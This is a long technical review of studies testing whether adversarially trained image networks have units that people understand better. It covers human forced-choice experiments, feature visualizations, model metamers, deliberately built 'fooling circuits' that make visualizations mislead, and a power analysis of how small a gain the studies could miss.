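Units can differ widely in clarity, and the averages don't show this. A network would score 80% if every unit scored 80%, but also if people were always right on 60% of its units and could only guess on the rest. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for properties that might predict which units are clear. The table gives the rank correlations for the two ResNet-50s, where 1 means that the two quantities put the units in the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. An asterisk marks $p < 0.05$.

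| Score with photographs, compared with | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with synthesised images | 0.11 | 0.27* |
| Depth of the layer (scores averaged by layer) | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Local contrast in the activation map | −0.24* | −0.14 |
| Share of values in the map that are zero or negative | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Share of photographs for which the whole map is zero or negative | 0.07 | 0.29* |

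The first row is the most relevant to the dispute. If clear synthesised images indicated clear units, the units people understood well from synthesised images should also be easy to understand from photographs. The robust network showed a weak tendency of this kind, and the standard network showed no significant one. Each unit's score is noisy because it is based on thirty answers, and noise pulls correlations towards zero, so the true relationship is probably somewhat stronger. GoogLeNet (0.37) and WideResNet-50 (0.46) had higher correlations than the robust network, so a link between the two scores isn't unique to adversarially trained networks.

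Layer depth had little effect on how easy units were to interpret in either ResNet. The robust network's clearest units showed no sign of clustering near the end, where the invariance argument is most convincing. In the two CLIP networks, however, later layers were clearly easier to interpret than earlier ones, with correlations between depth and interpretability of 0.39 for the CLIP ResNet and 0.64 for the transformer.

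The row on local contrast shows whether a unit that responds strongly to one small patch is easier to understand than one that responds faintly everywhere. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship in any of the convolutional networks. In the standard ResNet-50, higher local contrast was slightly correlated with lower interpretability.

They also expected units that respond to few images to be clearer, reasoning that such units detect something specific. The last row of the table offers some support for this in the robust network but not in the standard one, and they saw no strong relationship overall. None of the five correlations is significant in both networks. With ten correlations in the table, one or two of the asterisks could easily be due to chance.

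### Accuracy and human-like decisions

The nine networks also allowed a rough test of the more general idea that a network that behaves more like a person should have units people can understand. Zimmermann and colleagues had seen this as one reason to expect improvement. Networks trained on more data make decisions more consistent with human ones, perhaps because they use the features people use, and those features should be easier to recognise.

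They measured human-likeness with an existing benchmark that compares networks' decisions with people's, and plotted each network's rank against its interpretability score. More human-like networks did not score higher. ImageNet accuracy had no relationship with the scores when photographs were used, and with synthesised images the scores tended to fall as accuracy rose.

This is weaker evidence than the direct comparison of the two ResNet-50s. It covers only nine networks, seven of them in the synthetic condition, and they differ in architecture, size and data at once. The downward trend with synthesised images may depend heavily on the two best scorers, GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50, which are both less accurate than the standard ResNet-50. But the result is evidence against inferring that a network's units are understandable because its behaviour is human-like, an inference that defenders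 of robust networks also make.

### Less extreme photographs

The 80% score applies only to photographs at the very ends of a unit's range. Someone trying to understand a unit would also want to know how it responds to more ordinary images. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on the standard ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50 with less extreme query images. They kept the same references and took the strongly activating query from around the 99th percentile of the unit's responses (medium difficulty), the 95th (hard) or the 85th (very hard), pairing it with a correspondingly less extreme weakly activating query.

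An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit strongly, but about 12,800 training images activate it more strongly, compared with at most 199 in the easy version. Scores with photographs dropped sharply at this first increase in difficulty and kept falling as the task got harder. With synthesised images, which were tested only on the standard ResNet-50, people scored close to chance on a harder version.

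How far a unit's score fell in the harder version had little to do with its score in the easy one. So even if a unit has a near-perfect score in the easy version, people may understand it only at its extremes.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder versions were fair. If a unit behaved one way for its strongest images and another way for the rest, references from the first group would not help with queries from the second. They expected such a unit to show separate peaks in the distribution of its responses. In 15 random GoogLeNet units, they found a single peak with a smooth tail in each, so they took the units to behave the same way for the query images as for the references.

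This check is not entirely convincing, because GoogLeNet was not one of the networks in the harder tests and a smooth distribution can still contain a mixture. A unit that responds very strongly to cats' faces and a little less strongly to car bodies could easily have one peak and a smooth tail, and its top nine images might show only cats. The low scores would still be informative in that case, because a person who had seen only the top images would have misunderstood the unit.

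Because of a mistake in the experiment, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at every difficulty level. Zimmermann and colleagues reanalysed the results with just those 63 and found the same steep decline.

The study did not run the harder tests on the robust ResNet-50, though adversarial training could plausibly make more of a difference there. At the extremes, even a standard unit's photographs tend to have an obvious theme. Further from the extremes, the theme is fainter, and patterns that people can't see may account for more of a standard unit's response. Adversarial training is supposed to remove those patterns, but the study doesn't show whether a robust unit's score would fall more slowly than a standard unit's as the tests get harder.

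### Interpretability by design

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that neither the size of the model or dataset, nor the architecture, nor the training scheme improves the interpretability of individual units. The robust network's significant gain with synthesised images is compatible with this conclusion if we judge each unit by the kind of image that helps people most. For both ResNet-50s that is photographs, with which people score about 80% on either network. Synthesised images are more helpful for the robust network than for the standard one, but people still have no reason to use them instead of photographs. The study didn't show participants both kinds of image together, though, so a robust unit's synthesised images might still add something to its photographs.

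They also respond to the objection that the networks might already be interpretable and we only lack the right method of explanation. They accept that this is possible, and that a different method could rank the networks differently, since the scores from their two methods agree only in part. But they used the two most common methods, which they also consider the best available, and neither showed any benefit from scale. They also acknowledge that the test assumes features line up with individual units. They think this assumption can't be entirely wrong, because people do much better than chance on the test, but they don't claim that this rules out other ways for a network to encode features.

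Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that researchers who want interpretable units will have to design for interpretability, because "we do not get it for free" from better performance on other tasks. But training a network for interpretability requires measuring it repeatedly, and human testing is too expensive for that. Their study cost about $12,000 in worker payments and fees, and they estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They released IMI partly so that others could develop an automated substitute. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where the work began, reports in an overview, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the group has since built one and is now adapting it to push networks towards understandable units during training.

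## Whether a clearer visualization shows a clearer unit

People can recognise more in the images synthesised from a robust network, and the forced-choice test shows that they also learn more from them. It is still disputed whether the units themselves are clearer. The images could be clearer because the units respond to different things, or because gradient ascent finds better images for units that respond to photographs much as before.

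### Two explanations for the clearer images

Engstrom and colleagues favour what could be called the selectivity explanation. On this view, a standard unit responds partly to patterns that people can't see, while a robust unit responds to visible features, which appear in its synthesised image. If so, adversarial training should raise people's scores with both kinds of reference image.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggested the search explanation for their own result, that gradient ascent has fewer adversarial directions to follow in a robust network. If that is the only change, scores should rise with synthesised images and stay about the same with photographs.

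An invented example shows how one could improve without the other. Suppose a unit's response is the sum of a visible part, which detects stripes, and an invisible part, which detects a faint pixel pattern. Across photographs, the visible part varies with a standard deviation of 10 and the invisible part, independently, with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the whole response and the visible part is

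$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2+1^2}} \approx 0.995,$$

so the unit's top photographs will be full of stripes.

Gradient ascent changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the response most for a given size of change, regardless of how common the resulting pattern is in photographs. Suppose a change of a certain size can raise the visible part by 1 or the invisible part by 20, and that the two changes are at right angles. The steepest step then puts 20²/(20² + 1²), or 99.8%, of its squared length into the invisible pattern, and the image looks like noise. If adversarial training reduces the 20 to 0.1, 99% of the squared length goes into the stripes instead. The synthesised image changes from noise to a clear picture, but the correlation on photographs rises only from 0.995 to almost exactly 1, a difference no participant would notice.

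The unit in this example changed only in how it responds to a pattern that photographs barely contain. The answer therefore depends on how much of a standard unit's response to photographs comes from patterns people can't see. If the visible and invisible parts of the response both had a standard deviation of 10, the correlation would be only 0.71, the top photographs would have less in common, and removing the invisible part should help people with photographs too.

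The gain appeared with synthesised images but not with photographs, which fits the search explanation better. However, the test used photographs from the extremes of each unit's range, where a standard unit's visible part may be strongest.

### What people learn from photographs and synthesised images

If gradient ascent on a standard network tends to produce images unlike photographs, those images should be a poor guide to how units respond to photographs, even with regularisers. Borowski and colleagues had already found something like this in GoogLeNet, in a controlled laboratory experiment with ten participants in the first part and 23 in the second. They had expected photographs to be a simple baseline that the synthesised images would beat.

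In the first part, participants scored ten percentage points higher with photographs than with synthesised images, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, they scored close to chance. The second part repeated the comparison with new participants, and the gap was wider, at 91% with photographs and 72% with synthesised images. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, they still did better with photographs, scoring 73% compared with about 65%. Participants who knew convolutional networks did no better than the others.

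One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the query images are photographs too. But supporters of feature visualization see it as a strength that its synthetic images needn't look natural, because this should let the images show more precisely what a unit detects. Borowski and colleagues argue that if the synthetic images did show this more precisely, they should have helped people more.

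A better version of the objection is that a test in which both queries are ordinary photographs may understate the value of synthesised images. A participant who sees bird photographs for a unit that responds to feathers may wrongly conclude that it responds to beaks, but will still correctly choose a bird over a sand dune. A synthesised image that showed only feathers would correct the mistake but wouldn't improve the score.

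### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

After reviewers and audiences raised such points, the same group designed a test of causal understanding. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and covered part of each with a 90-by-90-pixel square, about a sixth of the picture. They tried every position for the square and kept two copies of each photograph, the ones that activated the unit most and least. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

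In the bird example, one copy might have the beak covered and the other the wing. Someone who knows that the unit responds to feathers should choose the copy with the wing showing, while someone who thinks it responds to beaks should choose the wrong copy. If synthesised images isolate causes, they should help most here.

Fifty crowdworkers did the test with each of five kinds of reference, and two of the researchers did it with all five. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

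| Reference images | Crowdworkers | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine synthesised images | 67 | 69 |
| Nine photographs | 67 | 73 |
| Five photographs and four synthesised images | 67 | 68 |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66 | 70 |
| None | 60 | 62 |

Synthesised images helped a little, but no more than photographs, and combining the two didn't help further. Even the blurred photographs, which directly indicate the relevant patch, were no better. People did fairly well without references because some occlusions reveal the answer. A rule that always chose the copy with the main object uncovered scored 63%.

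This weakens the claim that synthesised images have a special causal value, but the test was imprecise. A square of fixed size can't cover a feature exactly, and on a small bird it might hide both the beak and many of the feathers. In some trials the two copies activated the unit almost equally, and people tended to do worse on those. People scored only about seven points higher with the best references than with none, so a modest advantage for one kind of image would be hard to detect.

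The occlusion study also used only a standard network. The argument about isolating causes is more promising for robust networks, whose altered photographs helped Singla and Feizi tell whether a unit was responding to a cougar or to the wires in front of it. But the occlusion study doesn't show whether a robust network's images would reliably settle such questions.

### How an image can misrepresent a unit

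Synthesised images don't have to reflect how a unit behaves on photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks in which the images and the behaviour don't match.

One of their methods adds a small "fooling circuit" to a trained GoogLeNet. Take a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. A separate classifier $E$ looks at the input and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image. A new unit $A$ combines them:

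$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max(0,\; F + kE - k),$$

where $k$ is a number larger than any response of $D$ or $F$. Let $k$ be 100. For a photograph of feathers with $F = 6$ and $D = 1$, $E$ is 1, so the first term is max(0, −99) = 0 and the second is 6. The unit behaves like the feather unit. During gradient ascent $E$ is 0, so the second term vanishes and $A$ equals $D$. The procedure therefore draws a doughnut for a unit that ignores doughnuts in every photograph.

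The trick works because the classifier can easily tell synthesised images from photographs at every stage of the optimization, and it was right 99.49% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits to shuffle the visualizations of the whole last layer, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa.

Their other method needs no classifier. It works because synthesised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. They added a component that outputs zero until the unit's response exceeds the range that photographs produce, and then dominates the response. In a standard ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units of a layer nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

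Such circuits have to be built deliberately, so Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar separation in an unaltered GoogLeNet. They used units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known class, and compared the activity that different images caused in every earlier layer. A good visualization of the "cat" unit should cause activity similar to what cat photographs cause. On their scale, 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes.

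Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0, meaning that an image made to show a cat caused activity about as similar to that of cat photographs as a photograph of a pizza would. Similarity rose only in the last third. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because photographs from two other datasets, one with no ImageNet classes, still resembled others of their own class much more closely.

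This result supports half of the search explanation, that gradient ascent in a standard network can reach a strong response by a route not used for photographs. If adversarial training closes off such routes, a robust network's visualizations should score higher on the same check, but Geirhos and colleagues ran it only on GoogLeNet. Even a high-scoring visualization could mislead the viewer. In their example, every cow in the dataset stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check, even though the unit doesn't respond to the cow.

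### What it would take to guarantee a reliable image

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a perfect visualization would let someone predict a unit's response to a new image. In this scenario, the person knows exactly which image activates the unit most, which activates it least, and how strongly the unit responds to each.

A person generally can't predict how a unit responds to other images from only the images that produce its lowest and highest responses. Suppose two units each respond to a single pixel, with 0 when it is black and 1 when it is white. One stays at 0 until mid-grey and then rises to 1. The other rises to 1 by mid-grey and stays there. Both have the same extreme images, but at mid-grey the first responds with 0 and the second with 1. Someone who sees only the extreme images has to make the same prediction for both units, so at least one prediction will be off by 0.5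 or more. Someone who always guesses 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing a function is a neural network, or that it always rises with brightness, doesn't help someone predict its response from a visualization. Apart from functions too simple to matter here, they find one partial exception, a unit whose response provably changes slowly. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its responses to two inputs never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between them. They measure distance by the largest change to any one pixel value. If $L$ is known and small, the visualization can help someone tell only whether a response is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

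Robust networks look like natural candidates, since resisting small changes is related to having a small Lipschitz constant. But it follows from these definitions that the guarantee is very short-ranged. If the unit's response runs from $f_{\min}$ to $f_{\max}$, an image $x$ is certain to be in the upper half when

$$\|x - x_{\max}\|_\infty < \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2L}.$$

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the images that produce the minimum and maximum responses are at most a distance of 1 apart. $L$ is therefore at least $f_{\max}-f_{\min}$, and the right-hand side is at most 0.5. A photograph falls outside the guarantee if even one of its 150,528 values differs from the synthesised image by more than half the brightness scale, which will be true of almost every photograph.

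Adversarial training discourages rapid changes in the network's loss near training images, but it sets no known limit on how rapidly an individual unit's activation can change, especially near the random noise where gradient ascent begins. Both of Geirhos and colleagues' methods still worked on one of Salman and colleagues' robust ResNet-50s, trained against L∞ attacks. The classifier they had trained for GoogLeNet recognised the robust network's visualizations without retraining, with 99.19% accuracy overall. Making a layer's visualizations nearly identical lowered the network's accuracy on photographs from 63.9% to 63.8%.

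That small loss arose because synthesised images and photographs activated units to more similar degrees in the robust network, and for some units a photograph gave the stronger response. With a smaller gap between the two, the added component interfered slightly with the processing of photographs. The more similar activations are consistent with gradient ascent having fewer adversarial patterns to exploit. Geirhos and colleagues didn't report whether the altered network still resisted attack, which weakens the fooling results as evidence against robust networks. A network might not be able to stay robust with such a circuit added.

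The theory also gives no reason to prefer photographs to synthesised images. Two units can share the same top ten photographs and differ on the rest, so the impossibility results apply to photographs too. These results, however, concern the worst case. People predict units' behaviour from visualizations better than chance, so many real units behave as viewers assume, but viewers can't tell in advance which ones.

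For 84 GoogLeNet units, Geirhos and colleagues started gradient ascent from highly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. Units whose gradient turned less at the start had higher human scores with synthesised images (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and score). A measure of how straight the whole path was showed no relationship with the scores. They call the evidence very preliminary, but it suggests that training could make visualizations more informative by making gradient ascent simpler, which is closer to the search explanation than to a change in what photographs activate the units.

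### Impressions that nothing could contradict

Much of the original enthusiasm for robust units came from looking at pictures. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that a striking picture can make viewers feel strongly that they understand a unit, whether or not the picture is faithful. They borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár of a neuron that responds to random static. The single most probable image under such noise is a uniform grey square, so a method that looks for the neuron's "optimal" input may produce one. But the images that actually activate the neuron look like static, so the clean grey square would mislead a viewer about what the neuron responds to.

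They also object more generally to how researchers select units and test claims about them. Researchers can't inspect every unit, so they may choose the ones that look best, even unintentionally. Researchers may also see what they expect, as people do in a Rorschach inkblot. Claims that a network contains units with some property are also weak, because a few good examples will confirm them and a bad example doesn't refute them.

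Selecting units for interpretability made little difference, at least in GoogLeNet. Borowski and colleagues compared units picked as especially interpretable with randomly chosen ones. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference wasn't significant with either kind of reference image. Engstrom and colleagues also randomly chose the two robust units whose images they compared with photographs.

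The lack of a prediction is a more serious problem for that comparison. Someone who has seen a synthesised image of stripes and then looks for stripes in three photographs has a good chance of finding some, and the procedure doesn't define what would count as failure. The occlusion study measured how far participants agreed with one another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Those who had seen photographs scored 0.33, those who had seen synthesised images 0.14, and those who had seen no references 0.28. This suggests that people interpreted the same synthesised images differently, although the images came from a standard network and a robust network's might produce more agreement.

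Leavitt and Morcos recommend turning such impressions into falsifiable hypotheses. One would be that people, given the same kind of reference, can predict a robust unit's response better than a standard unit's, which the forced-choice test measured. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets further requirements for a claim to guide the repair of a network: interventions must have predictable effects, the criteria for success must be clear, and the claim must be about a stable unit.

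## Whether human-like perception in the whole network carries over to its units

Researchers have run several controlled experiments besides the forced-choice test, and robust networks did much better than standard ones. But these experiments test the activity of a whole layer or the network's final decision. They are evidence about units only if a layer that responds in a human-like way tends to consist of units people can understand.

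### Images that produce the same activity in a layer

Vision scientists use the word "metamers" for images that differ physically but look the same to people, because they produce the same response at some stage of the visual system. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to networks. They ran a photograph through a network and recorded all the activity $A$ at one stage, meaning the value of every channel at every position. Then they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels over 24,000 steps of gradient descent to reduce

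$$\frac{\|A - A'\|}{\|A\|},$$

where $A'$ is the activity that the adjusted image produces. The result is a model metamer. Each later stage depends only on the one before it, so the later stages match too, and the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph.

This is close to what Engstrom and colleagues did when they recovered images from the penultimate layer, but Feather and colleagues covered many stages and had people judge the results. If the network ignores only differences that don't matter to people's recognition, a metamer made from a photograph of a bear should still look like a bear. To test this, workers on Mechanical Turk saw an image for 0.3 seconds, then a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons, such as a bear, boat or keyboard. Guessing would be correct about 6% of the time.

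The metamer test detects the opposite mistake to the one that adversarial training corrects. The network responds to an unrecognisable metamer as it does to the original image, even though the two look completely different to people. Adversarial training doesn't directly penalise this mistake, so Feather and colleagues didn't know in advance whether it would help.

With standard networks, people recognised metamers from early stages, but their accuracy fell to near chance at the latest ones, where many metamers looked like noise. Metamers from all five adversarially trained image networks were significantly more recognisable. For the ResNet-50 trained at an L2 limit of 3, the effect was very large (a partial η² of 0.98, out of a maximum of 1). Training on random changes of the same size didn't have this effect, so the improvement depends on the changes being adversarial.

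Feather and colleagues also tested a regulariser that penalises fine detail. It made a standard network's metamers easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than a robust network's.

Even so, people couldn't fully recognise the late-stage metamers of any robust network, and many remained unrecognisable. The 16-way choice also inflates the scores, since a vague outline or patch of colour can be enough to rule out most of the icons.

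More robustness didn't reliably produce more recognisable metamers either. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two was 0.31 and not significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, resisted attacks about equally well, but one had much more recognisable metamers than the other. Feather and colleagues think adversarial training helps by removing features specific to one network. As support, they found that other networks also recognised a robust network's metamers better than a standard network's.

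### Asking people which images match

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, applied a similar procedure to the penultimate layer but asked an easier question. Workers saw the synthesised image and chose whether it looked more like the original photograph or the noise the search started from. In a second task, they matched synthesised images to three photographs, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. Three workers completed each survey of 100 images.

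Salman and colleagues had trained the robust ResNet-50 at $\varepsilon = 3$. Workers said its images looked like the original photograph rather than the starting noise 99.5% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the standard ResNet-50. In the matching task, the robust network scored 99.5% and the standard one 38.4%. The robust network still scored 97.1% when the three photographs were chosen to be similar.

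These near-perfect scores don't contradict the shortfall that Feather and colleagues found, because an image can look more like a photograph of a bear than like random noise and still not be recognisable as a bear.

Architecture also mattered. On a dataset of tiny photographs, people chose the original 96% of the time for a robust ResNet-18 but 39% of the time for a robust VGG16, although the two networks were about equally accurate under attack.

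Nanda and colleagues also showed that the result depends on how the search generates the images. Many different images produce nearly the same activity, and a regulariser affects which of them the search finds. They compared three versions of the search: one without a regulariser, one with a regulariser that favours natural-looking images, and one that looks for images unlike the original. To make the comparison at scale, they replaced the workers with LPIPS, an automated measure of how similar two images look to people. The table shows the percentage of synthesised images that were closer to the original than to the starting noise, according to LPIPS.

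| Network | No regulariser | Favouring natural images | Favouring images unlike the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 51 | 46 | 14 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The natural-image regulariser makes the standard network look better, which narrows the gap between it and the robust network. With the last version of the search, the robust network also does badly. So a robust network, too, treats as equivalent many images that look quite different to people, but an ordinary search from noise tends not to find them. Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without a regulariser, because the other two versions steer the image toward a result the experimenter has chosen.

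The LPIPS scores in the table shouldn't be read as human scores, because LPIPS was much stricter than people. On the survey images, the robust network scored 54% with LPIPS and 99.5% with workers. The last column is also partly circular, since the search used LPIPS both to push the images away from the original and to score the results. No workers judged those images, though the published examples look nothing like the originals.

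### Side vision and final decisions

A robust network's layer may resemble human vision only in the periphery. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, synthesised images that matched original images in the second-to-last layer of a robust or a standard ResNet-50. Twelve people looked at the centre of a screen while images appeared to the side for a tenth of a second. They could tell the standard network's images from the originals almost perfectly, however far to the side the images appeared. With the robust network's images, their accuracy fell towards chance as the images appeared further out. The same happened with images from a model of peripheral vision, which keeps local textures but scrambles their details. The robust network's images still look clearly different from the originals when viewed directly.

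An experiment on final decisions also favoured robust networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used networks to design small changes to photographs, then asked people to name the category they saw. Changes designed with robust networks altered about 90% of people's answers at an L2 size of 30, which is ten times the limit used in training but well below the usual distance between two photographs. Changes designed with standard networks had very little effect on people. A robust network's decisions therefore depend partly on features that people also use, but the experiment doesn't show which units carry those features, or whether any single unit does.

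### Why a human-like layer can have obscure units

Suppose a layer has two units, one for stripes and one for feathers. Call their responses $s$ and $f$, and replace them with two new units whose responses are

$$u = \frac{s+f}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{f-s}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

This rotates the layer's axes by 45 degrees. The responses to three photographs might be as follows.

| Photograph | Stripes ($s$) | Feathers ($f$) | New unit $u$ | New unit $v$ |
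|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
| Pigeon | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Snowfield | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zebra and the pigeon are 14.1 apart on both the old and the new axes, and each is still 10 away from the snowfield. But the stripe unit responded differently to the zebra and the pigeon, while $u$ responds equally to both.

The rest of the network can still produce the same output. If the next layer computed a zebra score as $s - f$, it can now compute $-\sqrt{2}\,v$, which again gives 10 for the zebra and −10 for the pigeon. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) generalizes this to two linear layers. The second layer can undo any rotation of the first, so a single neuron could represent almost anything without changing the network's output.

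None of the whole-layer tests would detect the rotation. The search for a metamer and Engstrom and colleagues' search for matching images both use only distances, so they would end at the same images. The network's decisions and its resistance to attack would also be the same.

With only two features, someone might still work out that $u$ responds to stripes or feathers. In a ResNet-50's penultimate layer, a random rotation would make each new unit a mixture of all 2,048 old ones, with a typical weight of $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or about 0.02. The photographs that most activated such a unit would probably have little in common.

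Feather and colleagues point out a more extreme case, a model that copies its input. It would pass the metamer test, because only the original image would produce the same activity. But each of its units would respond to the brightness of one pixel, and knowing this would explain nothing about how anyone recognises a bear.

Many standard measures for comparing networks with each other or with brains ignore rotations of a layer's responses. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that researchers designed them this way because they often care more about the geometry of those responses than about individual neurons. A high score on such a measure therefore doesn't show whether the units are interpretable.

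### Whether it carries over in practice

The rotation shows that a human-like layer needn't have understandable units, but training may not produce arbitrary rotations. Networks usually apply a nonlinear step to each unit separately, such as setting negative values to zero, which gives the units' axes a special role. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared copies of a small ResNet trained from different random starting weights, using a measure that does detect rotations. The copies matched best on their own axes, and the match got gradually worse as the axes were rotated. Separate training runs thus tend to arrive at similar units, and a change in what a layer responds to could well change its units too. But every run could still arrive at units that people find hard to understand.

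Comparing the two kinds of test is the best available check. In the surveys by Nanda and colleagues, people almost always matched the robust ResNet-50's images to the originals and almost never matched the standard one's. But in the forced-choice test with photographs, units from the two kinds of network scored about the same. If human-like perception in a layer carried over strongly to its units, such a large difference between the networks would probably have produced at least some difference in the unit scores. Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison of nine networks also suggests that it doesn't carry over strongly, since networks with more human-like decisions didn't have clearer units.

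The comparison is imperfect because the forced-choice test included few units from the last layers, where standard networks do worst on metamers. The two tests also use different images, and part of the gap may come from the search for metamers, as it may with feature visualizations. Feather and colleagues note that networks often match human judgments on natural images but behave quite differently from people on images derived from the networks themselves. The standard network's units could therefore be about as predictable on photographs as the robust network's, even though its metamers look like noise.

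### Agreement with human similarity judgments

Colin, Oliver and Serre measured both human alignment and the clarity of individual features, though in a different kind of network. Their paper, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, presented at a 2026 conference on computational neuroscience, compared six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled images, and the other four, CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, had learned from captions or from images alone. The paper lists no adversarially trained model.

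Colin and colleagues also tested features rather than neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's last layer to re-express the layer's activity as thousands of features, few of them active at once. The 228 participants saw a synthesised image of a feature, photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it responded. They then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. The networks scored between 71% and 86%, where 50% is chance.

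The researchers measured alignment with odd-one-out judgments, in which people pick the image least like the other two. One dataset covered fine-grained similarity, which is mostly about how images look, and another covered coarse-grained similarity, which is more about what they mean. Coarse-grained alignment predicted how well people located features (a correlation of 0.84, $p = 0.04$), but fine-grained alignment didn't (−0.41, $p = 0.42$).

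Neither result is secure, because the study compared only six networks. The fine-grained scores all lay between 83.5% and 87.8%, so there was little variation that could predict anything. The coarse-grained correlation was one of three the study tested, including one with accuracy, and it wouldn't remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The networks also differ in their training data and objectives, either of which could affect both scores.

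If the pattern holds up, its relevance to robust networks depends on which kind of alignment adversarial training improves. Teaching a network to ignore small changes in pixels seems closer to the fine-grained kind, which showed no benefit. But adversarial training also helped people recognise the category of a metamer, so it may affect the coarse-grained kind too. Running the same similarity and feature tests on a robust and a standard network with the same architecture would help show which kind it affects.

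## Whether the human test could have missed a gain

People did about equally well on the robust and the standard ResNet-50 when photographs were the guide. The simplest explanation is that adversarial training doesn't make units much easier to understand. But Zimmermann and colleagues might have tested too few units to detect a modest gain. The forced-choice test might also reward something other than understanding, in which case a real gain might not show up in the score.

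### How small a gain the study could detect

Zimmermann and colleagues used a power analysis to decide how many units to test. A power analysis calculates how much data a study needs for a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. They first ran a pilot on themselves and other members of their lab, using units from GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50. The two networks' average scores differed by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The researchers don't report which network scored higher, but they consider a difference of at least 10 points between two networks practically relevant.

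They wanted a 95% chance of detecting a difference of this size at a significance level of 0.01. They assumed a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the units' scores instead of their averages, because the scores should mostly lie between 0.5 and 1 and are unlikely to be normally distributed. This required 86 units per network. They chose 30 answers per unit, which keeps the standard error of a single unit's score below about 0.1. They then reduced the 86 units to 84 so that the trials would divide evenly among participants doing 40 each.

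The same figures give a rough idea of what the study could have missed. If the scores of a network's units have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the difference between two networks' averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{84}+\frac{0.15^2}{84}} \approx 0.023,$$

or 2.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 4.5 points. So even if the two ResNet-50s had come out exactly level, the true effect of adversarial training could have been a gain or a loss of up to about 4.5 points.

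The study could have missed a real gain of several points because it corrected for many comparisons. Zimmermann and colleagues compared all 36 pairs of networks, although their power analysis had allowed for only five tests. They used Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with a threshold of 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, and relaxes the threshold slightly for each subsequent p-value. At the strictest threshold, two averages have to differ by about 3.2 standard errors, or 7.4 points, to count as significantly different. The study had an 80% chance of observing a difference that large only if the true gap was at least about 9 points.

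The table gives the approximate chance of a significant result for different true gains.

| True gain from adversarial training | If this were the only comparison | With the strictest threshold for 36 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 25% | 3% |
| 5 points | 58% | 15% |
| 7 points | 86% | 43% |
| 10 points | 99% | 87% |

These figures are approximate because they compare averages, whereas the study compared ranks, and because their standard deviation comes from a pilot on a different pair of networks. The main study may have been more precise than the pilot suggests. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) read the standard ResNet-50's score off the published chart as 83.0%, plus or minus 2.0. If that margin is a 95% interval, like the chart's error bars, and the robust network's average was equally precise, the detectable gap falls from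 about 9 points to about 6. Zimmermann and colleagues published the individual answers, so anyone could replace these estimates with an interval computed from the actual scores.

The study is therefore good evidence against a ten-point gain but weak evidence against a gain of three or four points. Whether a gain that small would matter is partly a judgement. People were wrong on about 20% of trials, so a four-point gain would remove a fifth of their errors. A ten-point gain would remove half, so ten points is a demanding threshold for practical relevance.

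A larger benefit could also go unnoticed if it affected only a few units. Suppose adversarial training raised 8 of the 84 units from 50% to 90% and left the others unchanged. Those eight would go from incomprehensible to clear, but the network's average would rise by less than four points. A rank test would probably miss the change too, since most units would keep roughly the same rank.

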